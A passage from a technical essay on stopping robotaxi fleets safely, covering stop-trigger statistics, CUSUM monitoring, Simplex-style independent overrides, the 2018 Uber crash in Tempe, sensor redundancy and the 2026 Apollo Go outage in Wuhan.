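If two stops trigger a fleet stop, the rate of false fleet stops is 0.02 a day, or one in 50 days. Requiring three stops reduces that to one in about 6,000 days, or 16 years, but delays the response when the danger is real. Up to ten minutes can pass between the first stop and the third, and the fleet covers 2,500 miles in that time.

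The sixteen-year figure assumes that the cars' false stops are independent of one another. Suppose that 40 of the cars are driving west at sunset, and glare gives each a 10% chance of a false stop in the same ten minutes. The chance that at least three stop is then 78%. Rain has a milder effect on each car but lasts longer. If it multiplies the rate of false stops by ten, pairs become nearly 100 times as frequent and triples nearly 1,000 times. The three-car rule would then produce a false fleet stop about once every 80 hours of rain, or three or four times a year in a city with 300 rainy service hours a year.

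Stops caused by software and server failures are even less independent. Around 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped on the streets of Wuhan in one system failure, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). At 1.2 independent false stops a day, the hypothetical fleet would take about 12 weeks to have 100.

A cluster of false stops can still be a good reason to halt some cars. If an update makes overrides brake unnecessarily, the cars running it endanger the drivers behind them. The California State Assembly cites a study in which 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. NHTSA investigated Cruise in 2023 over inappropriate hard braking and closed the case the next year after a software recall.

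The operator can deal with much of this by matching the scope of the stop to what the stopped cars have in common. Three stops on one west-facing avenue at sunset justify closing that avenue for half an hour. If the three cars were on different streets but all had yesterday's update, the operator should stop every car that runs that version. The whole fleet should stop only when the stopped cars have nothing more specific in common. The sample table requires disagreements on different streets for this reason, but that doesn't help when rain covers the whole city. In heavy rain, the operator might raise the threshold or, better, lower every car's speed.

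Requiring a set number of events before a stop is useful when the cause is unknown. If engineers can identify the cause from the logs, one event can be enough. When a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, the maneuver came from software that every Cruise car shared, so waiting for a second injury would have added no evidence.

Waymo extended its freeway restrictions from one city to its whole service after repeated trouble with closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April, which Waymo's Field Safety Committee began to review on 20 April. The committee then restricted freeway driving in Phoenix, as The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports. On 18 May seven cars drove into closed lanes in the San Francisco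 Bay Area, and the next day Waymo suspended all freeway driving. It kept driving on surface streets, though it separately paused service in Atlanta because of flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

Freeway rides came back gradually from late July. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Sataua reports that three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California's ban followed on 11 November.

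The sample trigger of two cars in 24 hours would have taken Waymo off Phoenix's freeways on 19 April and off the Bay Area's on 5 November, before the incidents of 9 November. In May it might have prevented some of the seven entries, depending on how far apart they came and how quickly the company learned of them. The stricter rule for entries after a declared fix would have taken Waymo off all freeways at the first October incident. Such thresholds are easy to choose with hindsight, and with this one Waymo would have lost more than a month of freeway service over incidents that injured nobody.

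### Counting serious incidents by the day

Some dangers show up only as an incident rate that is too high. The operator first has to define a serious incident, for instance as an injury, an airbag deployment or any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist. Otherwise staff can argue that the latest incident wasn't serious.

Suppose that the invented fleet normally has one serious incident per million miles, or 0.18 a day, and that incidents are independent. The number in a day then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events. The chance of two or more in a day is

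1 − e^(−0.18) × (1 + 0.18) = 0.0144

That gives about five false alarms a year. The chance of three or more is 0.00085, or about one false alarm in three years.

If the true rate of serious incidents rises tenfold, to 1.8 a day, the fleet will reach a daily limit of two on a given day with probability 0.54. This will take just under two days on average, and the fleet will have had an average of more than three serious incidents by then. With a limit of three, the probability falls to 0.27, so the average wait is nearly four days and the average number of serious incidents is nearly seven.

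The probability of a defect after two or three incidents depends on how likely one was beforehand. A day with n incidents is 10^n × e^(−1.62) times as probable at the tenfold rate as at the normal one, which is about 20 times for two incidents and 200 for three. An operator that initially put the chance of a tenfold rise at 1% should raise it to about 17% after two incidents and 67% after three. On the day after an update, 10% might be a fairer starting point, and two incidents would raise that to 69%. This suggests a limit of three incidents on ordinary days and two in the days after an update.

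A count like this takes days to reach its limit, so when it does, the cars can finish their trips and park instead of braking in lane. If that takes 20 minutes, the fleet drives 5,000 more miles, which at the tenfold rate adds an expected 0.05 serious incidents.

Counting by calendar day can also miss incidents that happen close together, because two incidents an hour apart aren't counted together if midnight falls between them. A rolling 24-hour window fixes this but roughly doubles the false alarms, to about ten a year when the limit is two incidents.

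### Adding up evidence over weeks

Daily limits are poor at detecting a modest rise in the rate because the count restarts each day. A threefold rise would double or triple the number of injuries over a year, but a limit of three a day would take an average of 57 days to detect it.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps the earlier evidence. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for factory inspection. In a simple version for the invented fleet, each serious incident adds three points to a score, each day subtracts one, and the score never falls below zero. The operator acts when the score reaches 13. Five incidents in one day are enough to reach it, and so is one incident a day for a week.

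The three-to-one ratio follows from the rise the operator wants to detect. To detect a change from a rate a to a rate b, the best daily deduction is (b − a) / ln(b/a) incidents. For a rise from 0.18 to 0.54 incidents a day, the deduction is 0.33, or about a third of an incident. The 13-point limit determines how often false alarms occur.

| Rule | False alarms at the normal rate | Average time to notice a threefold rise | Average time to notice a tenfold rise |
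|---|---|---|---|
| Two incidents in a day | About five a year | 10 days | 1.9 days |
| Three incidents in a day | One in 3.2 years | 57 days | 3.7 days |
| CUSUM with a limit of 13 points | One in 3.6 years | 19 days | 3.7 days |

CUSUM detects a tenfold rise as quickly as a daily limit of three does, and a threefold rise three times as quickly, with about the same number of false alarms. An operator could run both, but would get somewhat more false alarms in total.

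Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, keeps a similar running total but also has a lower limit. When the total reaches that limit, the operator concludes that the rate is normal and stops counting. The test suits a one-time decision, such as whether to keep a new update, while CUSUM is better for monitoring that continues as long as the fleet drives.

Both methods need a reliable figure for the normal rate, which depends on the behaviour in question. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. The company knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. That is one citation every four or five days, so a daily limit would probably have missed the problem. The score above would also tend to drift back to zero, because over seven weeks it deducts more than the 12 citations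 would add. A rule for that behaviour alone, such as three citations in 30 days, would have reached its limit about nine days after the first citation, assuming the citations were evenly spaced and the company heard of each one promptly.

Waymo deployed a fix to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether that fix had failed, and that most of the violations had happened after the company said it was in place. If an operator resets every count with each release, errors from before the update no longer count towards a stop, even if the defect remains. It's safer to keep one count for each software version and another for each kind of error, and to continue the second through every update. Rudin and colleagues propose a similar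 measure, the number of repeated incidents from a problem the company had already identified.

### Fixed rules and human judgement

Fixed rules can trigger a stop faster and reduce the influence of financial pressure. A computer can count three stops in ten minutes at four in the morning, when the one person who would have noticed the pattern is asleep. A rule also takes some of the decision away from people who lose money while the cars are out of service. Cruise's chief executive may have been right that the dragging crash was a rare event, but his financial interest in keeping the cars running left him badly placed to judge.

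A longer list of triggers causes more false fleet stops. Twenty triggers that each cause one false stop in three years will cause nearly seven a year between them, unless they tend to go off on the same days. The operator should therefore set a limit on false stops for the whole list and divide it among the triggers. A trigger for a danger that would kill people within minutes, such as an intrusion, should get a larger share than one for a danger that builds up over weeks.

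The more serious objection is that nobody can list conditions they haven't foreseen. Koopman told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that robotaxis had run over charged fire hoses, dragged downed power lines along a street and hit a stopped bus. He described the AI in these vehicles as "good at things it has been taught, and bad at surprises". He was criticizing the driving system, but the objection applies at least as strongly to the override.

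Some of the conditions should describe outcomes instead of causes. Koopman wants companies to report every time a car substantially blocks a lane for more than 60 seconds after a safety stop. A trigger that counted such cars would cover a blackout, a server failure and the traffic cones that activists put on robotaxis' hoods in 2023, without naming any of them. The freeway recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), describes two faults: a car might fail to recognise a construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A trigger for misread signs would have missed the second fault, but a count of cars in closed lanes would include both.

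Triggers based on outcomes work only after the first failure, and sometimes after the first injury. To look ahead, Bloomfield and colleagues ask engineers to write down "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim about safety might be wrong, and then to answer each one. One example is that the analysis has left out certain hazards. For a list of triggers, the claim would be that it covers every danger serious enough to need a stop. Each surprise on the road is a defeater that needs either a new row in the list or a written reason for not adding one.

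An operator can add a row to its list of stop conditions much faster than it can fix a driving system. On 8 May 2026, a police officer waved a Waymo to a stop at an intersection. According to AutoSpies, cross-traffic then hid the officer from view, and the car rolled forward into a collision. Waymo finished updating its cars six months later, on 6 November. In the meantime, a new row could have required any car stopped by an officer to stay put until remote staff released it.

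Some dangers will match no condition on the list, so the list should also include a human order to stop. Rudin and colleagues expect the manager or shift leaders of an operations centre to decide on immediate measures, and the company's leadership to approve a longer grounding. A fleet-wide stop should count as an immediate measure, so the shift leader should be able to order one on a suspicion that matches no listed condition. But the shift leader should not be able to override a listed condition until the cars have stopped.

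## Building the independent override

Some conditions on the sample list leave no time to involve an operations centre. If a car isn't braking for something in its path, on-board equipment has to detect the failure and begin stopping the car within a fraction of a second. Aircraft designers have used a suitable four-part arrangement since the 1990s.

| Part | In a robotaxi | Name in the aircraft standard ASTM F3269 |
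|---|---|---|
| Complex controller | The driving system, which drives in normal service | Complex function |
| Simple checker | Compares the car's movement and surroundings with fixed limits | Safety monitor |
| Switch | Determines whose commands reach the brakes and motor | Run-time assurance switch |
| Safe fallback | Brakes the car to a stop and holds it there | Recovery function |

The checker, switch and fallback make up the override. Suppose a car is driving at 25 mph towards a stopped van. Many times a second, the checker calculates how far the car would travel before the fallback could stop it, and compares that with the distance to the van. While there is room to spare, the switch passes the driving system's commands through unchanged. If the room runs out and the driving system still isn't braking, the switch blocks its commands and the fallback brakes. The override works even if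 the driving system never detected the van.

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea, which engineers call Simplex, in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as an architecture that switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses two sorting programs to show how a system can safely use a component that nobody can verify. One program is slow but proven correct, and the other is fast but unverifiable. The fast program runs first, under a restriction that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. A simple check then confirms that the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always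 correct.

Driving has no equivalent check, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. A Simplex checker tests something easier, whether the fallback could still rescue the vehicle after that command. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a reserve controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the reserve controller can handle. Similarly, a driving system has to leave its override enough room to stop the car.

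ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns the arrangement into a formal method called run-time assurance. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the standard from a late draft. The designer lists the conditions in which the complex function will operate. The function may operate in a given condition only if a monitor can detect misbehaviour there and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Under the same rule, a robotaxi would have to stay off any road where the override can't stop the car in time.

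Car engineers call this arrangement doer/checker, or a monitor/actuator pair. Koopman and Wagner (2016) proposed it for automated vehicles in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* because it separates the simpler safety functions from the complex ones. Existing software safety methods can then cover the simpler functions, although the complex ones remain very difficult to certify.

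### What engineers can prove

An override's logic can be small enough to check completely. If it has five internal states, such as "watching" and "holding still", and ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 5,120 combinations, and a computer can test them all in a moment. By contrast, a single black-and-white image of one million pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10 to the power of 2.4 million possible values.

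Besides its size, a learned driving system is hard to prove correct because a proof needs a written statement of what the program should do, and much of the system's behaviour has none. Koopman and Wagner note in slides for the same work that the system's requirements are implicit in its training data, and that some of its algorithms can give different results when a test is repeated. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) add that conventional program proofs, which proceed instruction by instruction, don't work for trained neural networks. Researchers can prove narrower properties, for example that slight changes to one image won't alter a network's output, but this is far from proving that the network will recognise every pedestrian.

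Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes an architecture that prevents a learned component's unexpected behavior from affecting safety. This works only when the monitor can detect the behavior. Engineers can prove that the override brakes whenever its inputs meet a listed condition, but the list may still be incomplete or the sensors wrong.

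Sha names three properties that engineers need to prove. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component, the simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. The first is the easiest to lose in a car, because a shared computer, power supply or memory chip can break it.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

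The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The driving system classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

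Even then the system did not brake, because it was designed to wait one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber had added this "action suppression" because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The pause gave the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her during the pause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. After the pause, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was not designed to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

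The slow build-up of braking would have been a problem even without the pause. At 5 metres per second cubed, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, which is longer than the time left before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

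The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, City Safety, that could detect pedestrians. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. City Safety started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact. The car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

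The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at around 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. The NTSB still concluded that switching City Safety off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety. City Safety used a camera to identify people, so it may have contained learned components and might not qualify as an override in the sense used here.

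### Which sensors to read

An override can have its own sensors, read the driving system's, or do both. Its own can be few and cheap.

| The override's own sensor | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance and closing speed, even in darkness or fog | Shapes; it can also confuse stopped cars with bridges or manhole covers |
| Short-range lidar | The position of solid objects near the car | Distant objects, and near ones if the lens is dirty |
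| Contact strips on the bumpers and underbody | That the car has touched something | Everything before contact |
| Wheel-speed sensors | Speed, and a wheel that spins or locks | Everything outside the car |
| Inertial unit | Whether the car is slowing and turning as commanded | Everything outside the car, and light impacts |

Sensors that monitor the car itself are still useful. A mismatch in wheel speeds led the Cruise car to stop while it was dragging a pedestrian. But an inertial unit alone might have missed the collision in Tempe. The Volvo's restraint system registered a sudden deceleration only if the car lost 7 mph in one second, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and was still travelling at 37 mph 0.7 seconds later. An override that has to hold a car still after contact with a person therefore needs contact strips as well.

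The driving system's sensors have a much better view. Uber's car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a roof-mounted lidar that covered all directions to more than 100 metres. The override should take the sensors' data before any learned software has processed it. If it relied on the driving system's list of objects, it would inherit errors like those in Tempe, where the list kept changing although the lidar had been detecting something solid for five seconds.

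Without learned software, an override can do little with camera images except detect that a camera is dark or frozen. Sharing sensors therefore mostly means sharing lidar and radar. The override can use these to find a solid object in the car's path, but not to read a traffic light or recognise a school bus. *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), a keynote talk, makes a similar distinction between planning, which a doer/checker arrangement might make safe, and learned perception, which is harder to validate.

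F3269 requires an "input manager" to check any borrowed data of uncertain quality before the safety components use it. In a car, it could check that each lidar scan is recent, that no object has moved impossibly fast, and that the lidar and the override's own radar agree on the distance to the car in front. If the data fails the check, the override should ignore it and the car should slow to a speed that the override's own sensors can support. Data should flow only from the driving system to the override, so that a fault in the override can't blind the driving system.

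Waymo said in 2016 that its cars could still pull over after a glitch in one camera, because cameras, lasers and radars complement one another. That protects against a single failed sensor, but it helps less if mud covers several at once or they all lose power.

### How much shared failures cost

Suppose the override has two channels, one reading the driving system's lidar and radar and the other reading its own sensors. Each channel misses 1% of the situations in which the driving system has failed and only the override can prevent a crash. If the channels fail independently, both miss the same situation one time in 10,000.

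Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures have a shared cause, such as fog, and always affect both channels. If p is the chance that one channel misses a danger, then

chance that both miss = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers coincidental ones. With p at 1% and β at 5%, the result is 0.05% + 0.009%, or about 0.06%. With β at 30%, it is 0.3%, nearly all of it from the shared term. That is 30 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

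Separating the channels is therefore more valuable than improving their sensors. If 30% of failures remain shared, halving both channels' miss rates from 1% reduces joint misses from 0.3% to 0.15%. Leaving the miss rates at 1% but reducing the shared fraction to 5% reduces joint misses to 0.06%.

The 1% is an average over all dangers, and the channel that uses the driving system's sensors is likely to do worse than average when the override is needed. If the driving system failed because its lidar was blocked, a channel that reads the same lidar will probably fail too, and only the override's own sensors can help.

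Separate hardware doesn't remove every shared cause of failure. In a 1992 draft position, described in a National Academies book on digital controls in nuclear plants, the US nuclear regulator's staff considered software design errors to be credible common-mode failures. In early experiments where several teams independently wrote the same program, a significant proportion of the faults were similar, mostly because the teams had worked from the same specification. The override should therefore have its own specification, engineers and update schedule. An operator that updates both systems on the same night could put the same wrong assumption about braking distance into both.

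The operator must also decide whether one channel is enough to stop the car. Assume each channel raises one false alarm per 10,000 vehicle-hours, the rate used earlier for the whole override, and the channels share the same fraction of false alarms as of misses. The table shows the result for the invented fleet.

| Rule | Shared fraction | Dangers missed | False stops a day, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
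| One channel only | – | 1% | 1.2 |
| Stop if either channel calls for it | 5% | 0.06% | 2.3 |
| Stop if either channel calls for it | 30% | 0.3% | 2.0 |
| Stop only if both call for it | 5% | 1.9% | 0.06 |
| Stop only if both call for it | 30% | 1.7% | 0.4 |

Requiring both channels to agree before the car stops almost eliminates false stops, but the override then misses more dangers than a single channel would. One failed sensor can also disable the override, unless the car treats a silent channel as a signal to stop.

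Which rule is safer depends on how often the driving system fails. As in the earlier comparison of stopping with driving on, we assume that one in ten dangerous driving errors causes a serious injury if nothing prevents it. We also assume that one false stop in 1,000 causes a serious injury, about twice the earlier high estimate for a stopped car, which left out rear-end collisions. With 5% of failures shared, stopping when either channel calls for it causes 0.8 more serious injuries a year through false stops than requiring both, but it catches an extra 1.9% of dangers. The two effects balance when the driving system makes one dangerous error about every 150,000 miles.

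Requiring both channels to agree would be slightly safer if the driving system were better than that. But an operator installs an override mainly for the times when the driving system is worse than anyone expected. If a bad update caused one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, stopping when either channel signals would prevent about 12 more serious injuries over a year than requiring agreement would. That is a good reason to make stopping on either signal the standard rule, and to reduce false alarms within each channel instead.

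### Stopping distance and the speed limit it sets

An override can protect against an obstacle only if its sensors detect it far enough away for the car to stop. During a delay of t seconds before the brakes act, a car at speed v covers a distance of vt. It then slows at a steady rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/2a. The total is

d = vt + v²/2a

If a car starts braking after a delay of 0.5 seconds and slows at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 21 metres to stop from 25 mph, 61 metres from 45 mph and 120 metres from 65 mph. The delay includes the 0.3 seconds that the sample list allows for the driving system to respond.

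The formula also works in reverse. If a sensor has a range of R, the highest speed from which the car can stop within that range is

v = a × [√(t² + 2R/a) − t]

The ranges of the sensors on Uber's 2018 test car, as the NTSB gives them, show what this means in practice.

| Sensor | Range | Highest speed at which the car can stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic | 5 metres | 10 mph |
| Medium-range radar | 65 metres | 47 mph |
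| Roof lidar | 100 metres | 59 mph |
| Long-range radar | 180 metres | about 80 mph |

An override with only medium-range radar would be adequate for city streets. On a freeway, a car at 65 mph that started braking for an obstacle 65 metres away would still hit it at about 47 mph. Under the coverage rule in F3269, a car with this override would have to stay off freeways or keep below 47 mph. Long-range radar removes that limit, but its field of view was only 20 degrees on Uber's car. At a distance of 20 metres, it covers a strip 7 metres wide, so a person can easily step into the road from outside that strip.

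The table's figures are for a stationary obstacle that is visible from the start. Sensor range doesn't help when a person steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead. The override would slow a vehicle travelling at 25 mph only to about 21 mph before impact.

It also assumes good brakes and a dry road. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that Simplex may not work correctly when a physical failure changes how the system behaves. The fallback depends on calculations that may no longer be true of the damaged vehicle. Ice can have a similar effect. If it reduces braking to 1 metre per second squared, a car at 25 mph needs 68 metres to stop instead of 21. The override should therefore assume weaker braking in cold or wet weather, which means the car has to drive more slowly.

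Harder braking shortens the stopping distance but increases the risk of a skid or a rear-end collision. At 7 metres per second squared, a car stops from 65 mph in about 75 metres.

Engineers can also use the formula to check that the override won't interfere with ordinary driving. Suppose the driving system brakes steadily and stops 2 metres behind the car in front. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared or less, it always leaves the override more room than it needs. If it routinely waits until it has to brake at 4 metres per second squared, the override will call for braking at any speed above about 9 mph, so the driving system has to brake a little earlier than it could.

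### Power, brakes and conflicting commands

An override that shares the driving system's power supply can fail when the driving system does. The override therefore needs its own battery, computer and connection to the brakes. Beyerer and colleagues built a reserve of hydraulic pressure into their prototype brake, which is one way to make that connection work without electricity.

Two systems with access to the brakes can send conflicting commands. The brake module in Uber's Volvo had no way to assign priority if City Safety and Uber's system both sent commands. Uber and Volvo later agreed on priorities that depended on the circumstances. A fixed rule is easier to verify. If the override can only brake and cut drive power, the rule can be to obey whichever command calls for harder braking. A faulty override could then stop the car unnecessarily, but couldn't make it accelerate or steer into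 a cyclist.

Because the rule is fixed, the override might stop a car on a railway crossing. A map of crossings would help only if the override also had the car's exact position, and then a positioning error could prevent it from braking. It is probably better to keep the override simple and alert remote staff immediately when a car stops on a crossing.

Pulling over is better than braking in lane for most fleet-wide stops on city streets, but an override that can only brake can't do it. The driving system can pull the car over while the override supervises. When an order to pull over arrives, the override starts a timer and measures the distance travelled. If the car hasn't stopped within 30 seconds or a tenth of a mile, or if something solid comes too close, the override brakes in lane. If the order is to stop in place, the override brakes immediately.

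Nagarajan and colleagues note that an aircraft may return control to the complex function once it is back within normal limits, if the designer prevents rapid switching back and forth. A robotaxi's override should instead hold the car until an authorized person releases it, because the driving system is suspect.

In *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020), Fu, Groote and colleagues designed a car with much of this separation and checked its logic by computer. The normal channel drives the car. A safety channel has its own sensors, controller and network, and can pull the car over using simpler algorithms. An emergency channel only brakes, and uses no sensors. If the main controller fails, the safety controller cuts power to it before taking over, so that the failed controller can't send stray commands.

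The team described each component as a set of states and had software explore every combination of states that the car could reach, more than a billion of them. The final design met five requirements, including that exactly one working component is always in control of the vehicle.

An earlier version had passed the same check as long as the network could hold only one or two waiting messages. With room for three, the checking software found a deadlock after more than ten days of computing. Fault reports from the safety controller had filled the network and blocked the main controller's command to change mode. The team fixed this by letting the main controller read incoming reports while its own command waited. The deadlock occurred in the relatively simple fault-handling logic, not in the learned part of the car, and engineers would have had little chance of finding such a fault on the road.

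The proof depends on generous assumptions. The model assumes that every fault is detected and that the power supply and the safety channel's network cannot fail. It also considers only combinations of faults that leave some way to stop, and treats the car as safe as soon as an emergency stop begins. However, a driving system that misjudges a flooded road may not report a fault. The design compares the normal and safety channels, which might reveal the error, but the proof assumes these comparisons work.

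When the safety channel has a fault, Fu and colleagues let the normal channel drive to the nearest repair shop. That is reasonable for one robotaxi, since its driving system is unlikely to fail on the way too. If the overrides in 50 cars fail within an hour, the operator should suspect a common cause that may also have affected the driving systems, so those cars should pull over instead.

### Why teams switch overrides off

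Uber left City Safety off because its radars operated on the same frequencies as Uber's, so each system might have misread the other's signals, and because the brake module couldn't rank their commands. Streetsblog (2019) reports Uber's explanation that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver, and that its automatic braking was not compatible with a self-driving system at the time. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quotes a different reason from the NTSB's preliminary report, to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report links the fear of false alarms to the one-second pause in Uber's own system, and the compatibility problems to City Safety.

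The fear of false alarms was reasonable. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. An override that brakes for shadows would cause more of these crashes. It would also annoy passengers and interrupt tests, and engineers who have watched it make 20 false stops may not trust it the next time it brakes.

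Uber also relied on a person at the wheel as the main safeguard in an emergency. It had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. A robotaxi has nobody on board to take over, so switching off its override leaves the driving system without a backup.

Uber resolved the technical objections before it resumed testing in December 2018. It moved its radars to another frequency, settled which brake commands took priority and left City Safety on. It also shortened the one-second pause in stages, testing the effect, and then removed it. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but its cars were by then driving no faster than 25 mph, so this may not hold at higher speeds.

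For the invented fleet, the case for accepting some false stops is strong. The override would make 2.3 false stops a day, or about 850 a year, causing 0.85 serious injuries on the assumption above. It would offset those injuries by catching about nine dangerous errors a year, which is one every 7.7 million miles over the fleet's 66 million annual miles. An operator would need very good evidence that its driving system made dangerous errors less often than that before arguing that the override did more harm than good.

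When a launch is close and the override keeps interrupting rides, good arguments may not be enough to keep it enabled, so the car should make the override hard to disable. When no human is on board, the car should start driving only if the override signals that it is working. Disabling the override should require a recorded decision by someone not responsible for ride numbers or passenger comfort.

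If the override causes too many false stops, the team can slow the cars down while it looks for the cause. At 15 mph the stopping distance is 9 metres instead of 21, so the override has less than half as much road to check and fewer objects can trigger a false stop.

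## Getting the stop order to every vehicle

An override can stop its own car for any listed danger that its sensors detect. But signs of a faulty update or a server intrusion are more likely to appear at the operations centre, so the centre needs a way to reach every car's override. The three basic designs for this differ mainly in what a car does when its radio link fails.

| Design | How the centre stops a car | What the car does if the link fails |
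|---|---|---|
| Broadcast command | It sends an order to stop | Keeps driving |
| Heartbeat | It stops sending a signal that it normally repeats every second or so | Stops within seconds |
| Drive permission | It withholds the next renewal | Keeps driving until the permission lapses, then stops |

A broadcast stop command is quick, and a network fault can't trigger it. But it doesn't reach a car in a tunnel without coverage, and an attacker can block it by cutting the link. A heartbeat signal solves both problems because cars stop when they no longer receive it, but any network fault longer than a few seconds then stops cars that have nothing wrong with them.

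*AutoRally* (Goldfain, Drews and colleagues, 2018) describes a fleet of six robot trucks that uses both. The trucks are one-fifth scale, weigh about 22 kilograms and can reach 90 kilometres an hour on a test track. One button at the base station stops every truck within radio range. The station transmits the button's position five times a second, so a truck that misses one message can pick up the next a fifth of a second later.

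The trucks' software acts on the latest message, which suggests that a truck whose radio failed just after a "go" message would keep driving. A relay on a separate radio link covers that case by disconnecting the throttle if the signal from a handheld transmitter fails or the truck loses power. This heartbeat signal works well on a closed track, where a stopped truck has no passengers and won't block an ambulance.

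### The Wuhan outage

An outage in Wuhan may show how a heartbeat affects a large fleet in traffic. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that callers began telling the city's traffic police at about 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were standing in the road. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more. Some had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Police reported no injuries, although other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

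Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, gives the account of a passenger named Lu, whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. His car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody at customer service answered his calls. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message citing a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded.

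The cause remains uncertain. After a preliminary investigation, police called it a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later, states, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered minimal risk manoeuvres that stopped them where they were. Neither the police nor Baidu appears to have published a final explanation.

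The passengers' accounts are fairly consistent with a lost link, but they don't prove that one occurred. Another passenger's screen showed "Driving system malfunction" and a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Both messages could be accurate if the software classifies a lost link as a malfunction. Lu's car could evidently still drive when it left the carriageway, which is evidence against a complete failure of its driving system.

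If a lost link was the cause, the design had a second weakness, because a network failure that stops every car can also cut off the remote staff who would normally help them. During San Francisco's blackout, the staff were slow to answer, but the cars could still reach them.

China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, so Baidu and other companies couldn't add cars or enter new cities. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan also stopped while the authorities investigated.

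### What China's new standard requires

China was already turning its voluntary 2024 standard for driving systems into a mandatory one. According to ifeng, the final draft of 16 June 2026 requires the driving system to handle an unstable link or a failure of remote assistance itself, using a reasonable control strategy, and forbids it from leaving the problem to remote staff.

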